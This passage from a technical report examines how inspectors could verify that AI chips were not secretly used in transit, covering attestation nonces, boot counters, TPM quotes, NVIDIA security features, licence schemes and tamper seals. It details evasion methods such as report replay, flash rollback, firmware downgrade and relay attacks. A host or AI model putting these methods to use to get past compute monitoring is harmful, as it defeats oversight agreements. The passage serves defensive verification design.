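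Replaying old attestation reports is the easiest attack on a usage record. To restore the flash memory of 1,000 chips, an attacker needs access to 1,000 circuit boards, but saving 1,000 reports takes only a short program and a little disk space.

### Choosing and releasing the arrival nonce

An arrival nonce stops the replay only if the host could not have known or guessed it while the chip's count was still 413.

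If the nonce had only four digits, the host could have the chip sign 10,000 reports on the first evening, one for each possible nonce, all with a count of 413. At ten signatures a second, that would take about 17 minutes. Once it received the verifier's nonce, the host would present the matching report. NVIDIA's GPUs use a 32-byte nonce, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A chip that signed a million reports a second for three weeks would cover about two trillion of them. A long nonce doesn't help if it follows a pattern, such as the date plus a serial number. The IETF's *RFC 9334*, the attestation framework by Birkholz and colleagues, therefore specifies a nonce that the device being checked can't predict.

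The verifier also has to keep the nonce secret until the chip arrives. Suppose the inspectorate sends site B a list of random 32-byte nonces on 28 February, along with the delivery schedule. The host reads the list, boots the chip once on 1 March, and has it sign the right nonce at a count of 413. The host can then use the chip for three weeks and still present a signed reply with the right nonce and the old count of 413. An inspector who carries the nonces into the country on a laptop has much the same problem if the host can search the laptop.

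It is safest for the verifier to generate the nonce when the chip is in its custody and switched off. If the host learns the nonce a day before handing over the chip, it can hide up to a day of use. Chips that arrive on different days also need different nonces, because the host would learn a shared nonce from the first delivery.

### Why departure needs a nonce too

An old departure report doesn't obviously help the host. The counter only goes up, so an old report would give a lower count and make the arrival count look worse.

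A departure report without a nonce would, however, give the host an excuse for unexplained boots. Suppose the report shows 412 and the chip arrives with a count of 419. If the chip could have signed the report at any time in February, the host can claim that the six extra boots took place at site A, during maintenance. A nonce prevents this claim. If the inspector sends the nonce at 10:00 on 1 March and receives the reply at 10:01, the count was 412 at some point in that minute. If the inspector then stays until the power goes off, any unexplained boots must have happened after the chip left.

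The departure nonce also matters when a chip never arrives. Without one, a host could divert 1,000 H100s on 1 January, present saved reports on 1 March, ship dummies, and declare the crates lost on 10 March. The inspectorate would think the chips had been out of sight for nine days instead of 68. If a forbidden training run takes 1,000 H100s about twelve days, the host could complete five runs in 68 days but none in nine.

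The two nonces have to be different, because if the verifier reused the departure nonce on arrival, the host would know it for the whole trip.

### A new report can describe an old state

A nonce shows when the chip signed the report. It doesn't show that the count in the report is right.

If the host has restored an earlier copy of the chip's flash memory, the chip signs the new nonce together with a false count of 413. Preventing this requires protecting the stored count, for example with a seal tied to a fuse counter. A nonce also does not help against someone who has extracted the chip's signing key, because that person can sign any nonce.

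A nonce establishes what the IETF calls a "rough" time. It gives one time for the whole report, however old the individual values in it are. For example, a device might save some values when it starts and sign them only when it gets a network connection and receives a nonce.

The IETF does offer a way to limit the age of a value. If the verifier trusts the device to measure how long it held the value before signing, then

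age of value ≤ (*t*_checked − *t*_sent) + (*t*_signed − *t*_made).

A verifier can calculate the maximum age of an attested value by adding two time intervals. The verifier measures the first on its own clock, from sending the nonce to checking the reply. The device reports the second, from creating the value to signing it. If these are 2 seconds and 40 seconds, the value is at most 42 seconds old.

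This doesn't expose a rollback. The chip calculated 413 a few seconds before signing, but from an outdated 412. Adding the age of the 412 wouldn't help, because the chip can't tell how long the number has been in flash. In such cases the IETF counts a value as new from the moment the device copies it into a statement for the report, so a number that the host restored from a three-week-old copy would get today's date.

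### When the chip that answers is somewhere else

A nonce doesn't show where the chip was when it signed. In a relay attack, the host forwards the verifier's nonce to a genuine chip at another location and passes back the reply.

An identity check will reveal whether a different chip has answered. The verifier records the chip's public key at site A and, at site B, accepts only a reply signed with the matching private key. NVIDIA's attestation results also include an identifier for the individual GPU.

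But the chip that left site A could answer from somewhere else. Suppose the host moves it to a hidden data centre, boots it once and leaves it running for three weeks, while the crate that reaches site B contains a broken chip with a copied label. When the verifier sends its nonce, the host relays it to the hidden data centre, where the real chip signs it with the right identity and a count of 413. The host hasn't needed to roll back the memory or load old firmware, because the chip has started only once since departure, as it would have on an honest trip.

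To prevent this, the verifier needs physical control of the chip. It can receive the chip switched off, compare the package with photographs from site A, and install the chip in its own test machine with no network connection. A shielded room would also block a hidden radio. This is slow for a large shipment, so the verifier might test only a random sample. Unplugging the chip and sending another nonce wouldn't be enough. A reply would prove that the host was relaying messages, but a careful host would stop forwarding them when the power went off.

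Response times can help a little in detecting relayed requests. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so relaying a request to a chip 150 kilometres away adds at least one millisecond to the reply. However, chips also vary in how long they take to sign a report, and even small operations can take noticeably longer in some modes. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that switching on a B200 GPU's protected mode added about 12 microseconds to the time needed to hand it a single task. Light could travel to a building 1.8 kilometres away and back in that time. A time limit could plausibly rule out a data centre in another province, but not one in a neighbouring building. Measuring distances of a few metres would require a special circuit that replies within nanoseconds, which manufacturers would have to build into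 new chips.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of existing GPU attestation as proving that a cloud customer's protected virtual machine is communicating with a genuine, uncompromised GPU. The customer then encrypts its data for that GPU and has little reason to care which building the GPU is in. An inspectorate needs to know where the GPU is as well as whether it is genuine and uncompromised.

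### Timestamps and epoch identifiers

One of the two alternatives to nonces that the IETF describes is for the device to put a signed timestamp in its report, so the verifier doesn't have to send a challenge. But the verifier has to trust the device's clock, and the IETF notes that many trusted execution environments can access only a clock outside the protected area.

The problem is worse for a chip in transit, because a clock without a battery stops when the power goes off and somebody has to set it again. A host that can set the clock could move it to 22 March on the evening of 1 March, have the chip sign a report at a count of 413, and present the report three weeks later. The TPM standard suggests timestamps as a possible replacement for nonces in online protocols, and it allows the owner to move a TPM's clock forward but not back. This prevents anyone from backdating a document, but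 it still allows a host to put a future date on a report and present it later.

The other alternative to a nonce is an epoch identifier, a value that a central distributor sends to all participants at regular intervals. Each device includes the latest one in its reports. Many devices can share an identifier, so the verifier doesn't have to store a separate nonce for each. This saves very little memory here, since 1,000 nonces of 32 bytes take up only 32 kilobytes.

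The host also learns each identifier as soon as the distributor sends it out, so it could have the chip sign a report immediately and then use the chip until the identifier expired. The IETF recommends that verifiers accept several recent identifiers, because messages can be slow to arrive. If the identifier changed daily and the verifier also accepted the previous day's, the host could hide almost two days of use. The IETF also warns that an attacker who delays the identifiers can trick a verifier into accepting an old report as fresh, and that detecting lost or reordered messages doesn't prevent this.

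A nonce needs one extra message per check, which is negligible for a chip that moves once a year. Timestamps are more useful at a monitored site, where a chip may report every hour. If the chip has a tamper-proof clock, the verifier can use one nonce exchange to measure the difference between that clock and its own, and then rely on timestamps. It must repeat the exchange after any power cut that stops the clock.

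### Two TPM quotes, before and after a journey

TPMs already sign a report, called a quote, that contains much of what an inspector would want. It includes the nonce, the name of the signing key, a firmware version number, and fingerprints of the software the computer started. The nonce field accepts any data that fits, so two inspectorates that distrusted each other could each choose a random number and have the TPM sign a fingerprint of both numbers.

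A quote also contains four values about time and restarts:

- The reset count goes up each time the TPM starts without any saved state.
- The restart count goes up when the TPM continues from a saved state, for example after the computer has been asleep. It returns to zero at every reset.
- The clock adds up the time the TPM has been powered, in milliseconds, plus any forward adjustments.
- The safe flag shows whether the clock might be repeating values it has already reported, which can happen after a sudden power cut.

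The Trusted Computing Group gives an example of why the reset count is necessary. A computer reports that it is running trusted software, switches to untrusted software, carries out a transaction, resets, and then reports trusted software again. Both reports are genuine and new, and only the reset count shows that the computer reset between them.

Here are two invented quotes for a journey, with an alternative arrival quote for a host that secretly ran the machine in six sessions of 80 hours:

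| Field | Departure | Arrival, honest trip | Arrival, hidden use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | *N*_A | *N*_B | *N*_B |
| Reset count | 412 | 413 | 419 |
| Restart count | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock | 9,300 h 0 min | 9,300 h 10 min | 9,780 h 10 min |
| Safe flag | yes | yes | yes |

The ten minutes on the honest trip cover the time before the shutdown at site A and after the start at site B.

The clock and the reset count each reveal activity that the other can miss. A TPM may go as long as 70 minutes between saves of its clock, and a sudden power cut can erase the running time since the last save. The host could keep the clock from advancing by cutting the power repeatedly, but each restart would raise the reset count. One long session would add only one to the reset count, but most of its running time would show on the clock. The host could also slow the clock by up to 32.5%, though that wouldn't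 be enough to hide three weeks.

If the machine saves the TPM's state when it shuts down at site A, the host can still hide a session on the way. Resuming from the saved state raises the restart count to 1 but leaves the reset count at 412. If the host then cuts the power, the boot on arrival is a reset, which gives a reset count of 413 and a restart count of 0, just as on an honest trip. A session of less than 70 minutes might leave no trace except a "no" in the safe flag, which changes back to "yes" when the TPM next saves its clock. The verifier can prevent this by making sure the machine saves no resumable state at departure and by requiring a restart count of 0 on arrival.

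An owner can also clear a TPM, which sets its reset count and clock to zero. The host could then restart the TPM until the count reached 412 again, and move the clock forward to match. But clearing the TPM makes the previous owner's keys unusable, unless they can be copied out of it. The verifier should therefore require the same non-copyable key to sign both quotes.

When a TPM signs with one of the owner's keys, it disguises the counts for privacy by adding a constant that differs from key to key. The verifier only needs the difference between counts, so it can still use disguised values such as 70,412 at site A and 70,413 at site B.

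The command described in Arch Linux's *tpm2_readclock(1)* prints the clock, both counts and the safe flag, but the verifier shouldn't accept this output. The TPM doesn't sign it, so the host could change any of the values.

A server's TPM would be a poor substitute for a counter in the AI chip because it counts its own starts, not those of the GPUs in the same machine. The host could move the GPUs to another server, use them there for three weeks, and put them back without switching the TPM on.

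### How the nonce travels to an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs sign their own attestation reports. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user on NVIDIA's developer forum outlined the process. Software generates a nonce and asks the GPU's driver for a report. The driver passes the request to a processor inside the GPU, which returns signed measurements of the GPU's state.

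Gu and colleagues traced how an H100's attestation report is generated and checked. The GPU signs the report with an attestation key derived from measurements of its firmware and a secret in its fuses. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from that key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate because a malicious driver could supply a false one. It then checks the report's signature and compares up to 64 measurements with NVIDIA's published reference values.

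NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that NVIDIA's verification software can return. One of them is whether the nonce in the report matches the nonce given to the GPU. "True" means only that the two numbers match. If the host's software chose the nonce, it could have done so weeks earlier, so a match does not show that the report is recent.

In some existing set-ups, the software that collects the report chooses the nonce. Intel describes a GPU attestation service in which a program on the customer's side generates the 32-byte nonce and sends it with the GPU's evidence. This is reasonable for a customer checking a GPU it rents, but in an inspection that program might be running on the host's machine. The IETF's *Freshness for Evidence in CSRs* (2026), a draft standard for certificate requests, requires the nonce to come from the verifier or from the party that relies on the result. NVIDIA's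 tools should allow this, since the *Attestation C SDK* lists one function for creating a nonce and another for importing one.

A host that controls the network could also replay old replies about certificate revocation. The verifier asks NVIDIA's online service whether it has revoked any of the certificates, for example because somebody extracted a key, and the host could answer with a reply saved before the revocation. The verifier can prevent this by putting a separate nonce in each request, and NVIDIA's software reports whether the replies contain the right nonces.

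NVIDIA offers a remote service that checks the GPU's report and returns a signed verdict. If that verdict reaches the inspectorate through the host, the host could also substitute an old verdict. The verdict includes the nonce used for the attestation, so the inspectorate should compare that nonce with the one it generated and not rely on a result of "true" alone.

With these precautions, an inspectorate could establish that a particular GPU had just signed a report. But NVIDIA's list of results doesn't include a boot count, so the inspectorate would have no number to compare with 413.

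## What current AI accelerators provide

NVIDIA's signed reports don't include a boot count, but its GPUs do record the total number of seconds they have had their driver loaded. NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, part of the manual for its GPU management library, describes a query that returns this total. The query is fairly new, and NVIDIA's *Change Log* lists it among the additions in version 595 of the library. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) defines the total as a whole number, which would take 136 years to overflow at the usual size of 32 bits.

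This total would work well for detecting hidden use of a chip in transit. Suppose a GPU leaves site A with a total of 33,480,000 seconds, or 9,300 hours. A ten-minute test at site B would add 600 seconds, while three weeks of hidden use would add about 1.8 million. The verifier could easily tell the two apart, as long as the host can't restore the old total.

### A usage record on the circuit board

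The GPU keeps the total in its InfoROM. NVIDIA's manual for its nvidia-smi command-line tool describes the InfoROM as a small, persistent store of configuration and state data. It is flash memory on the GPU's board, the kind of storage that a host can most easily copy and restore.

The integrity check that NVIDIA documents for the InfoROM is a software function that reads it from flash and verifies its checksums (*cuda.core.system.InforomInfo*). This detects damage but not the restoration of an earlier copy. NVIDIA may have a stronger protection that it hasn't described, but until it describes one, a verifier should assume that a host with access to the board can restore an earlier total.

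NVIDIA's *Data Persistence* and the nvidia-smi manual give the lifetimes of several values that could reveal use:

| Value | How long it lasts | Can an administrator clear it with nvidia-smi? |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the driver loaded | Across restarts, in the InfoROM | The manual lists no command for this |
| Lifetime count of memory errors | Across restarts, in the InfoROM | Not on Ampere (the generation before the H100's) or later |
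| Memory errors since the driver loaded | Until the driver shuts the GPU down | Yes |
| Statistics for each program | Until the driver unloads | Yes |

Memory errors happen while a chip is running, so an increase in the lifetime error count between the two sites would be evidence of use. An unchanged count would prove little, because a chip can run for weeks without an error. NVIDIA's software can't clear the count on newer GPUs, but someone may still be able to rewrite the flash.

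The driver-loaded total has other weaknesses besides restoration. The GPU writes its "black box" data, which includes the total, to the InfoROM in occasional bursts. If the host cuts the power between bursts, the GPU presumably loses the record of the time since the last one. The query also returns an unsigned number through a driver on the host's computer, so a dishonest host could change the number on its way to the verifier without altering the flash.

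The host might even be able to stop the count by running an altered driver, since NVIDIA has published the source code of its main GPU driver. Whether this would work depends on whether the driver or the GPU's own firmware does the counting, which the verifier would need to learn from NVIDIA.

### The security processors

Newer NVIDIA GPUs contain a Foundation Security Processor, which is a better place to keep a usage count than the InfoROM. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes this processor in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the later Blackwell generation. It is the GPU's root of trust, and it starts running permanent code as soon as the power comes on, without waiting for the host computer.

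Once the driver loads, it sends the next piece of firmware to the security processor, along with a fingerprint, a public key and a signature. The security processor checks them and starts that firmware, which then checks and starts the software that manages the GPU.

This permanent code would be the natural place for a boot counter, but NVIDIA can't add one to chips it has already made. On those chips, replaceable firmware would have to count boots.

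Gu and colleagues describe two more features that an inspectorate would need. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacturing, and only SEC2, a further security processor, appears to have access to it. The key that signs the GPU's reports depends partly on the firmware, so an ordinary update can change it. A new signing key alone therefore doesn't mean that somebody swapped the chip, and a verifier should recognise a GPU by its identity certificate.

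Most of this is difficult to inspect. NVIDIA shows these processors in diagrams but leaves their exact roles largely undocumented, so Gu and colleagues inferred them from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages. They couldn't establish which processor produces the attestation report. It is the Foundation Security Processor according to an NVIDIA talk, but SEC2 according to the company's patents. Gu and colleagues note that the answer doesn't affect a cloud customer's security, because the customer trusts both. It matters more to an inspectorate, which would want to know which code updates the count and who can change that code.

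#### A protected mode that the host can turn off

The H100's strongest protections apply only in its confidential-computing mode. In ordinary mode, the host's administrators can freely read and change the GPU's control registers, the memory locations through which a computer operates the device. When Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million positions in that register space with confidential computing on, all but 1,042 returned zero or an error. The researchers could not determine what most of the remaining registers do, and asked NVIDIA to explain.

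The GPU can store the setting for confidential-computing mode in an attached EEPROM, and a change takes effect at the next reset. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the InfoROM holds the persistent values of several settings, including this one. If a usage recorder worked only in this mode, the host could switch the mode off, use the chip for three weeks, and switch the mode back on before delivery, without rolling anything back. To prevent this, the recorder would have to work in every mode, or the chip would have to record each mode change somewhere the host can't rewrite.

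The H100 has some protection against replay while it is running. Each encrypted channel that copies data to or from the GPU changes a value with every message, so an old message fails its authentication check if the host sends it again. Gu and colleagues found a weaker point in the channel that carries management commands. The GPU and the driver encrypt the commands, but not the markers that show which command comes next, so a host might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The encryption keys for these channels belong to a single session and protect only messages in transit, not a record stored in flash while the power is off.

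### What NVIDIA means by rollback protection

Petrie's 2024 paper on licensing AI chips quotes an NVIDIA product brief for one version of the H100. According to the brief, a component called the CEC provides "rollback protection and key revocation" and checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU can boot. Petrie infers that the H100 must have some protected non-volatile memory, because rollback protection requires a secure place to store the minimum firmware version.

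That inference is sound, but the memory might not be in the GPU. Gu and colleagues identify the CEC as a separate Microchip controller that is present on only some boards. NVIDIA told customers in a notice that products without it still have secure boot and firmware rollback protection, which the root of trust inside the GPU provides. Those products lack key revocation and "firmware attestation", which presumably means reports about firmware from the CEC itself, since the H100 also signs its own reports. An inspectorate would have to record which boards have the CEC, and would want to know whether a host could discard the stored minimum version by replacing it.

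It also matters which firmware the protection covers. Gu and colleagues found that the software that manages the GPU usually comes with the driver, which loads it into the GPU at start-up. The host therefore chooses a version every time the chip starts. If NVIDIA put a boot counter in this software, the host could avoid the counter by installing an older driver, unless the GPU rejects old versions of this software too. The Linux kernel documentation doesn't list a version number among the items the driver sends for checking during loading, although the signed firmware could contain one.

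NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* tells users of confidential computing on HGX boards, which carry several GPUs, that rollback from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". This could mean that the hardware enforces a strict minimum version by refusing the old firmware. It could equally mean that NVIDIA hasn't tested the combination and won't help customers who try it.

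An inspectorate could test this by updating a few boards to 1.8.0 and then trying to start them with 1.7.1. It should write the old release directly to the firmware memory, because a refusal by NVIDIA's update program wouldn't show whether the board itself blocks the release. If 1.7.1 starts, the notice is only advice; otherwise, the boards block at least that release.

Even then, the verifier needs to read the minimum version at departure. Petrie didn't know whether NVIDIA's signed reports include it, and suggested that NVIDIA add it as another field if they don't.

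NVIDIA also lists glitching countermeasures and firmware revocation among the features it added in the Turing and Ampere generations. The list doesn't show how well these features would withstand a government that had a laboratory and several weeks to attack the chip.

### A licence the host could use twice

Under Petrie's 2024 design, an AI chip would work only with a licence from a regulator. NVIDIA could deliver the scheme to existing hardware as a firmware update. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

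Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip, has a serial number and allows a certain amount of use, such as 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in about a week. After secure boot, the chip looks for a licence that names it, has a valid signature and has a higher serial number than any licence the chip has used before. It records the serial number, counts down the allowance as it works, and halts at zero.

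If the chip keeps its list of used licences in ordinary flash, the host can restore an earlier copy and use a licence again. Petrie recognised that signing the list wouldn't prevent this.

Petrie thinks it would be better to count licences in fuses, as chips already do for firmware versions. He guessed that chips in general have "maybe 10s or 100s" of bits free, but noted that the space left on the H100 is unclear. With 100 free fuses and a new licence every week, a chip would run out in less than two years. It would run out sooner if it restarted often, because it loses the rest of its allowance whenever the power goes off. Petrie suggested issuing larger licences less often.

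The same guess gives a rough idea of whether an existing chip could count boots in transit. If the chip stored three copies of each step, 100 spare fuses, the top of Petrie's range, would give it 33 steps. A design that uses two steps per journey could then cover 16 journeys, which is probably enough for the life of the chip. Ten spare fuses, the bottom of the range, would cover only one journey, which would make the scheme nearly useless. Only the manufacturer can say how many spare fuses a particular chip has, and it would also have to confirm that firmware can still burn them after the chip has left the factory.

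Licences also create a problem for a chip in transit, because an owner can save them up. If a host had three unused weekly licences when the chip left site A, it could run the chip for three weeks without breaking any rule the chip enforces. Petrie proposes that, before issuing more licences, regulators ask for signed evidence that the chip has used its earlier ones.

#### Asking again at every start

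For chips without spare secure memory, Petrie's fallback is for the chip to request authorisation at each boot, so the host has no stored list to restore. Each request contains random data, so nobody can sign it in advance. An authorisation covers a set number of operations, and then the chip must request another.

An inspectorate could check whether it had authorised the chip between 1 March and 22 March. If it hadn't, and the licence check worked, the chip did no useful work in that time, whatever its flash memory contains.

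However, the fallback gives the regulator the power to switch off somebody else's chips, which a rival state might never accept. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the inspected state could instead approve its own licences, using a small set of chips known to the verifier, while the verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The verifier would learn of every licence but couldn't refuse one.

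### Off-switches and sealed enclosures

A firmware licence check is a single point of failure. To avoid this, Petrie's 2025 off-switch design spreads thousands of hardware security circuits across the chip. Each circuit blocks a small but essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data, unless it has received its own licence. Each has about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of a chip with as many transistors as the H100.

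The random number that each licence has to match is 128 bits long. If a number ever repeated, an old licence would work again, so Petrie calculated the risk. He assumed a million chips with a thousand circuits each, and two licences per circuit per day for five years. That comes to 3.65 × 10¹² licences, and the chance that a new number matches any of the earlier ones is

3.65 × 10¹² / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁶.

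(Petrie gives 10⁻²⁵, because his total is ten times larger than his own assumptions imply. Either chance is negligible.)

However, a random number generator is hard to audit, and a sabotaged one might repeat numbers. Petrie therefore suggests that some circuits use a counter made of antifuses and combine its value with the circuit's identity to form the number. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses per circuit. But Petrie warns that an attacker might disable the high voltage needed to write to the antifuses. The counter would then stay at the same value, and the circuit would accept an old licence again.

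Petrie mainly considers the threat from a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats an attack by a state as a more ambitious case. A host that wanted to run 1,000 H100s for twelve days would use far fewer chips and might have a government's resources.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design intended from the start to resist attacks by states. The AI chip, its memory and a separate "guarantee processor" would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor would sit between the chip and the outside world, so it could observe what goes in and out, keep records and sign statements about them. An attempt to open the enclosure would trigger the erasure of the secret keys, and could also burn fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

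The enclosure would help protect a usage record because it would contain the flash memory. If a host broke in to restore an old copy, the enclosure would destroy the key the host needs for a valid report. But it would have to be able to do this even in a crate with no outside power.

The guarantee processor would also stop the AI chip from working if its firmware hadn't been updated for a set period, such as three months. This would limit how long an attacker could use a flawed release, but a three-week journey is much shorter than that limit, so the verifier would still have to check at departure that the firmware meets the minimum version. The processor would need a clock that keeps running while the chip is off, or time spent in storage wouldn't count towards the limit.

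Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Both 2025 designs need new hardware, so neither helps with existing H100s.

### How far to trust the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that security features inside the chip offer the greatest transparency, because every other method has to infer what a chip did from outside measurements or from people. Some of these features are already common because they protect customers' data.

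But according to the same report, current chips and the next generation are probably not secure enough. It cites researchers with small budgets who have defeated leading companies' protections. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Manufacturers rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and faster chips sell better than more secure ones. A hardware flaw may be fixable only by replacing the chip.

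These criticisms vary in strength. The number of vulnerabilities found depends partly on how hard people looked. The report also notes that phone security has improved, and that there is no public method for breaking the start-up protection of an up-to-date iPhone. Its complaint that NVIDIA's GPUs have no region reserved for security seems out of date for Hopper and Blackwell, which have a Foundation Security Processor. However, the presence of that processor doesn't show that outsiders have tried thoroughly to break it.

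According to the report, existing mechanisms may turn out to be secure enough, and the worst flaws will probably be in complex or changeable ones. A boot counter is about as simple as a mechanism can be, which helps, but it still depends on secure boot to protect its code and on the attestation key to sign the count it reports. The report raises concerns about both.

Certification provides only limited assurance. *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, a consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the process, reports that the H100 has passed FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment, at Level 2 of four. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that enclosures for AI hardware should meet something like Levels 3 and 4, with additional requirements. A certified device can also have a serious flaw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a graduate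 student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop.

Researchers have extracted attestation keys from some platforms, including the AMD server processors whose older firmware exposed the keys. A host with a chip's key could sign any count, minimum version and nonce, which would defeat every defence that depends on the chip's reports. Petrie's off-switch is less exposed to key theft because its main circuits store no secret key, only the regulator's public key.

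A key can also leak before the chip is finished. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate its own key, because if someone generates the key elsewhere and copies it in, a copy might remain outside the chip. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's identity key as burned in during manufacturing, which doesn't establish where it was generated. An inspectorate should ask where, particularly if the manufacturer answers to one of the parties to the agreement.

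### Questions for each manufacturer

An agreement would have to cover other accelerators too, including those from AMD, Google and Huawei. Answers about NVIDIA's chips can't be assumed to apply to them, and the flaws researchers found in AMD's server processors don't show how AMD's AI accelerators behave. Even within one company, the details change between generations. NVIDIA's management library already supports Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but that doesn't reveal how Rubin boots or what its fuses hold.

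A chip built around Caliptra would have some advantages, because Caliptra's rules for minimum versions and fuses are public. But the manufacturer still decides how many fuses to include and how to form the root secret, so an inspectorate couldn't treat the use of Caliptra as a guarantee.

The table below compares what a transit check needs with the public evidence about NVIDIA's H100. An entry in the last column means that the feature is missing or that NVIDIA's public descriptions don't establish whether it exists.

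| Needed feature | Publicly documented | Undocumented or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Security processor that starts from permanent code | Yes, on Hopper and Blackwell | Exact division of work between the security processors |
| Unique key for signing reports | Yes, derived from an identity key in fuses | Whether a copy of the identity key ever existed outside the chip |
| Minimum firmware version | NVIDIA states that the chip has rollback protection | Which firmware it covers, and whether a signed report includes the minimum |
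| Usage record that survives a power cut | Time with the driver loaded, in the InfoROM | A boot count |
| Protection of that record against restoration | A checksum, which doesn't provide it | A seal tied to a counter that only goes up |
| Spare fuses for counting boots | No; Petrie guesses tens or hundreds on AI chips | The number on the H100, and whether firmware can burn them |
| Fresh signed report | Yes, with a 32-byte nonce | A usage value covered by the same signature |
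| Resistance to physical tampering | FIPS 140-3 Level 2 | Evidence that it would withstand a state with weeks of access |

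## A departure and arrival check, worked through

A verifier could combine the separate defences into a single check, as in the illustrative protocol below. The protocol needs a chip that records its boot count in fuses and includes the count in its signed reports. NVIDIA's public documentation doesn't describe such a chip. In the protocol, an early stage of the replaceable firmware does the counting, as it would have to on existing chips.

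At site A:

1. The host installs the current firmware, which has security version 10. The verifier has the chip raise its minimum version to 10 and restart.
2. The verifier arms the boot counter, so that every later boot burns a fuse before the chip can do any work. Arming it brings the count to 412.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, *N*_A. The chip signs it together with its identity, firmware fingerprints, minimum version and count.
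4. The verifier checks the report on the spot and confirms that enough unused fuses remain. It then watches the power go off and makes sure that the chip has saved no state from which it could resume.

At site B:

5. The verifier takes custody of the chip while it is off, compares the package with photographs from site A, and installs the chip in its own test machine.
6. The verifier generates a second nonce, *N*_B, and switches the chip on. This boot takes the count to 413.
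7. The chip signs *N*_B with the same kinds of values as before. The verifier accepts the report if it comes from the same chip, contains *N*_B, and shows a minimum version of at least 10, a working version check and a count of 413.

On a chip that counts only in transit, the numbers would be much lower than 412, but the steps would be the same.

The first step has to come before the signed report. Petrie advises checking, ideally with attestation, that the minimum version has gone up. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes monitoring large training runs through logs kept on AI chips, likewise suggests that chips attest to a firmware update before the inspection.

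The verifier also has to do the first boot at site B itself, because a chip that arrives already running could have been in use for the whole trip on a single boot. In general, the verifier should expect a boot count of 412 plus the number of boots it has watched. For example, if its test machine crashes and it has to start the chip twice, it should expect 414.

### The three attacks

Suppose the host tries a state rollback. It copies the board's memory when the count is 412, boots the chip six times and puts the copy back. The fuses still show 418, so the arrival boot produces 419.

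To attempt a firmware downgrade, the host installs version 7, which doesn't count boots. The chip compares 7 with its minimum of 10 and doesn't start. The count stays at 412, and the chip correctly passes the arrival check at site B because it has done no work.

To attempt a replay, the host boots the chip once in transit and saves a signed report showing 413. The report can't contain *N*_B, because the verifier hasn't generated *N*_B yet.

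A fourth attack, the relay, uses a chip still running elsewhere to answer the verifier. It fails because the verifier is holding the chip being checked and has connected it to the verifier's own machine.

### Removing one defence at a time

The table shows what happens to each attack when the verifier leaves out one defence and keeps the others.

| Version of the check | State rollback | Firmware downgrade | Replay | Relay |
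|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defences in place | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Count kept in flash instead of fuses | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Minimum version left at 7 | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| No nonce at arrival | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Host keeps the chip during the arrival check | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

In each of the last four rows, the host can use the chip for three weeks and still show 413. The defences barely overlap, so a strong fuse counter doesn't make up for a missing nonce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly argues that a whole inspection regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational cheat will target that part.

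Two entries need qualifying. If the verifier uses its own test machine, then even without a nonce, the host would have to hide a device on the chip's board that answers in the chip's place to carry out a replay. If the report passes through the host's server, a short program is enough.

Leaving the minimum at 7 could also do more damage than the table shows. If version 7 has a flaw that exposes the chip's signing key, the host does not need any of the four attacks.

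Removing the departure nonce lets the host claim that unexplained boots took place before the trip. It doesn't let the host produce a false 413, so the table leaves the nonce out.

### A secret that use destroys

The boot counter increases each time somebody uses the chip. The opposite approach is to give the chip something at departure that any use destroys, then check on arrival that the chip still has it.

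The idea comes from Roger Johnston, a physicist who led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tested tamper-indicating seals, the tags and bolts that show whether somebody has opened a container. In *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006) reported using simple tools to defeat all 244 of the seals they studied closely. The median time for the fastest attack on each seal was 43 seconds. Expensive electronic seals did little better than cheap mechanical ones, and each extra dollar spent on a seal added an average of 0.3 seconds to the attack time.

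Those results are striking, but the team confirmed only 7% of its 393 attacks in rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* (2006). For 34%, it had nobody to test the attacks on and relied on its own judgement.

Johnston traced much of the problem to a basic flaw in conventional seals, which have to store the evidence that they were opened until an inspector arrives. This gives the intruder time to erase or hide that evidence, or to fit a new seal. Johnston's "anti-evidence" seals instead store a secret when the inspector installs them and erase it as soon as they detect an intrusion, so a missing secret at inspection means that somebody has been inside.

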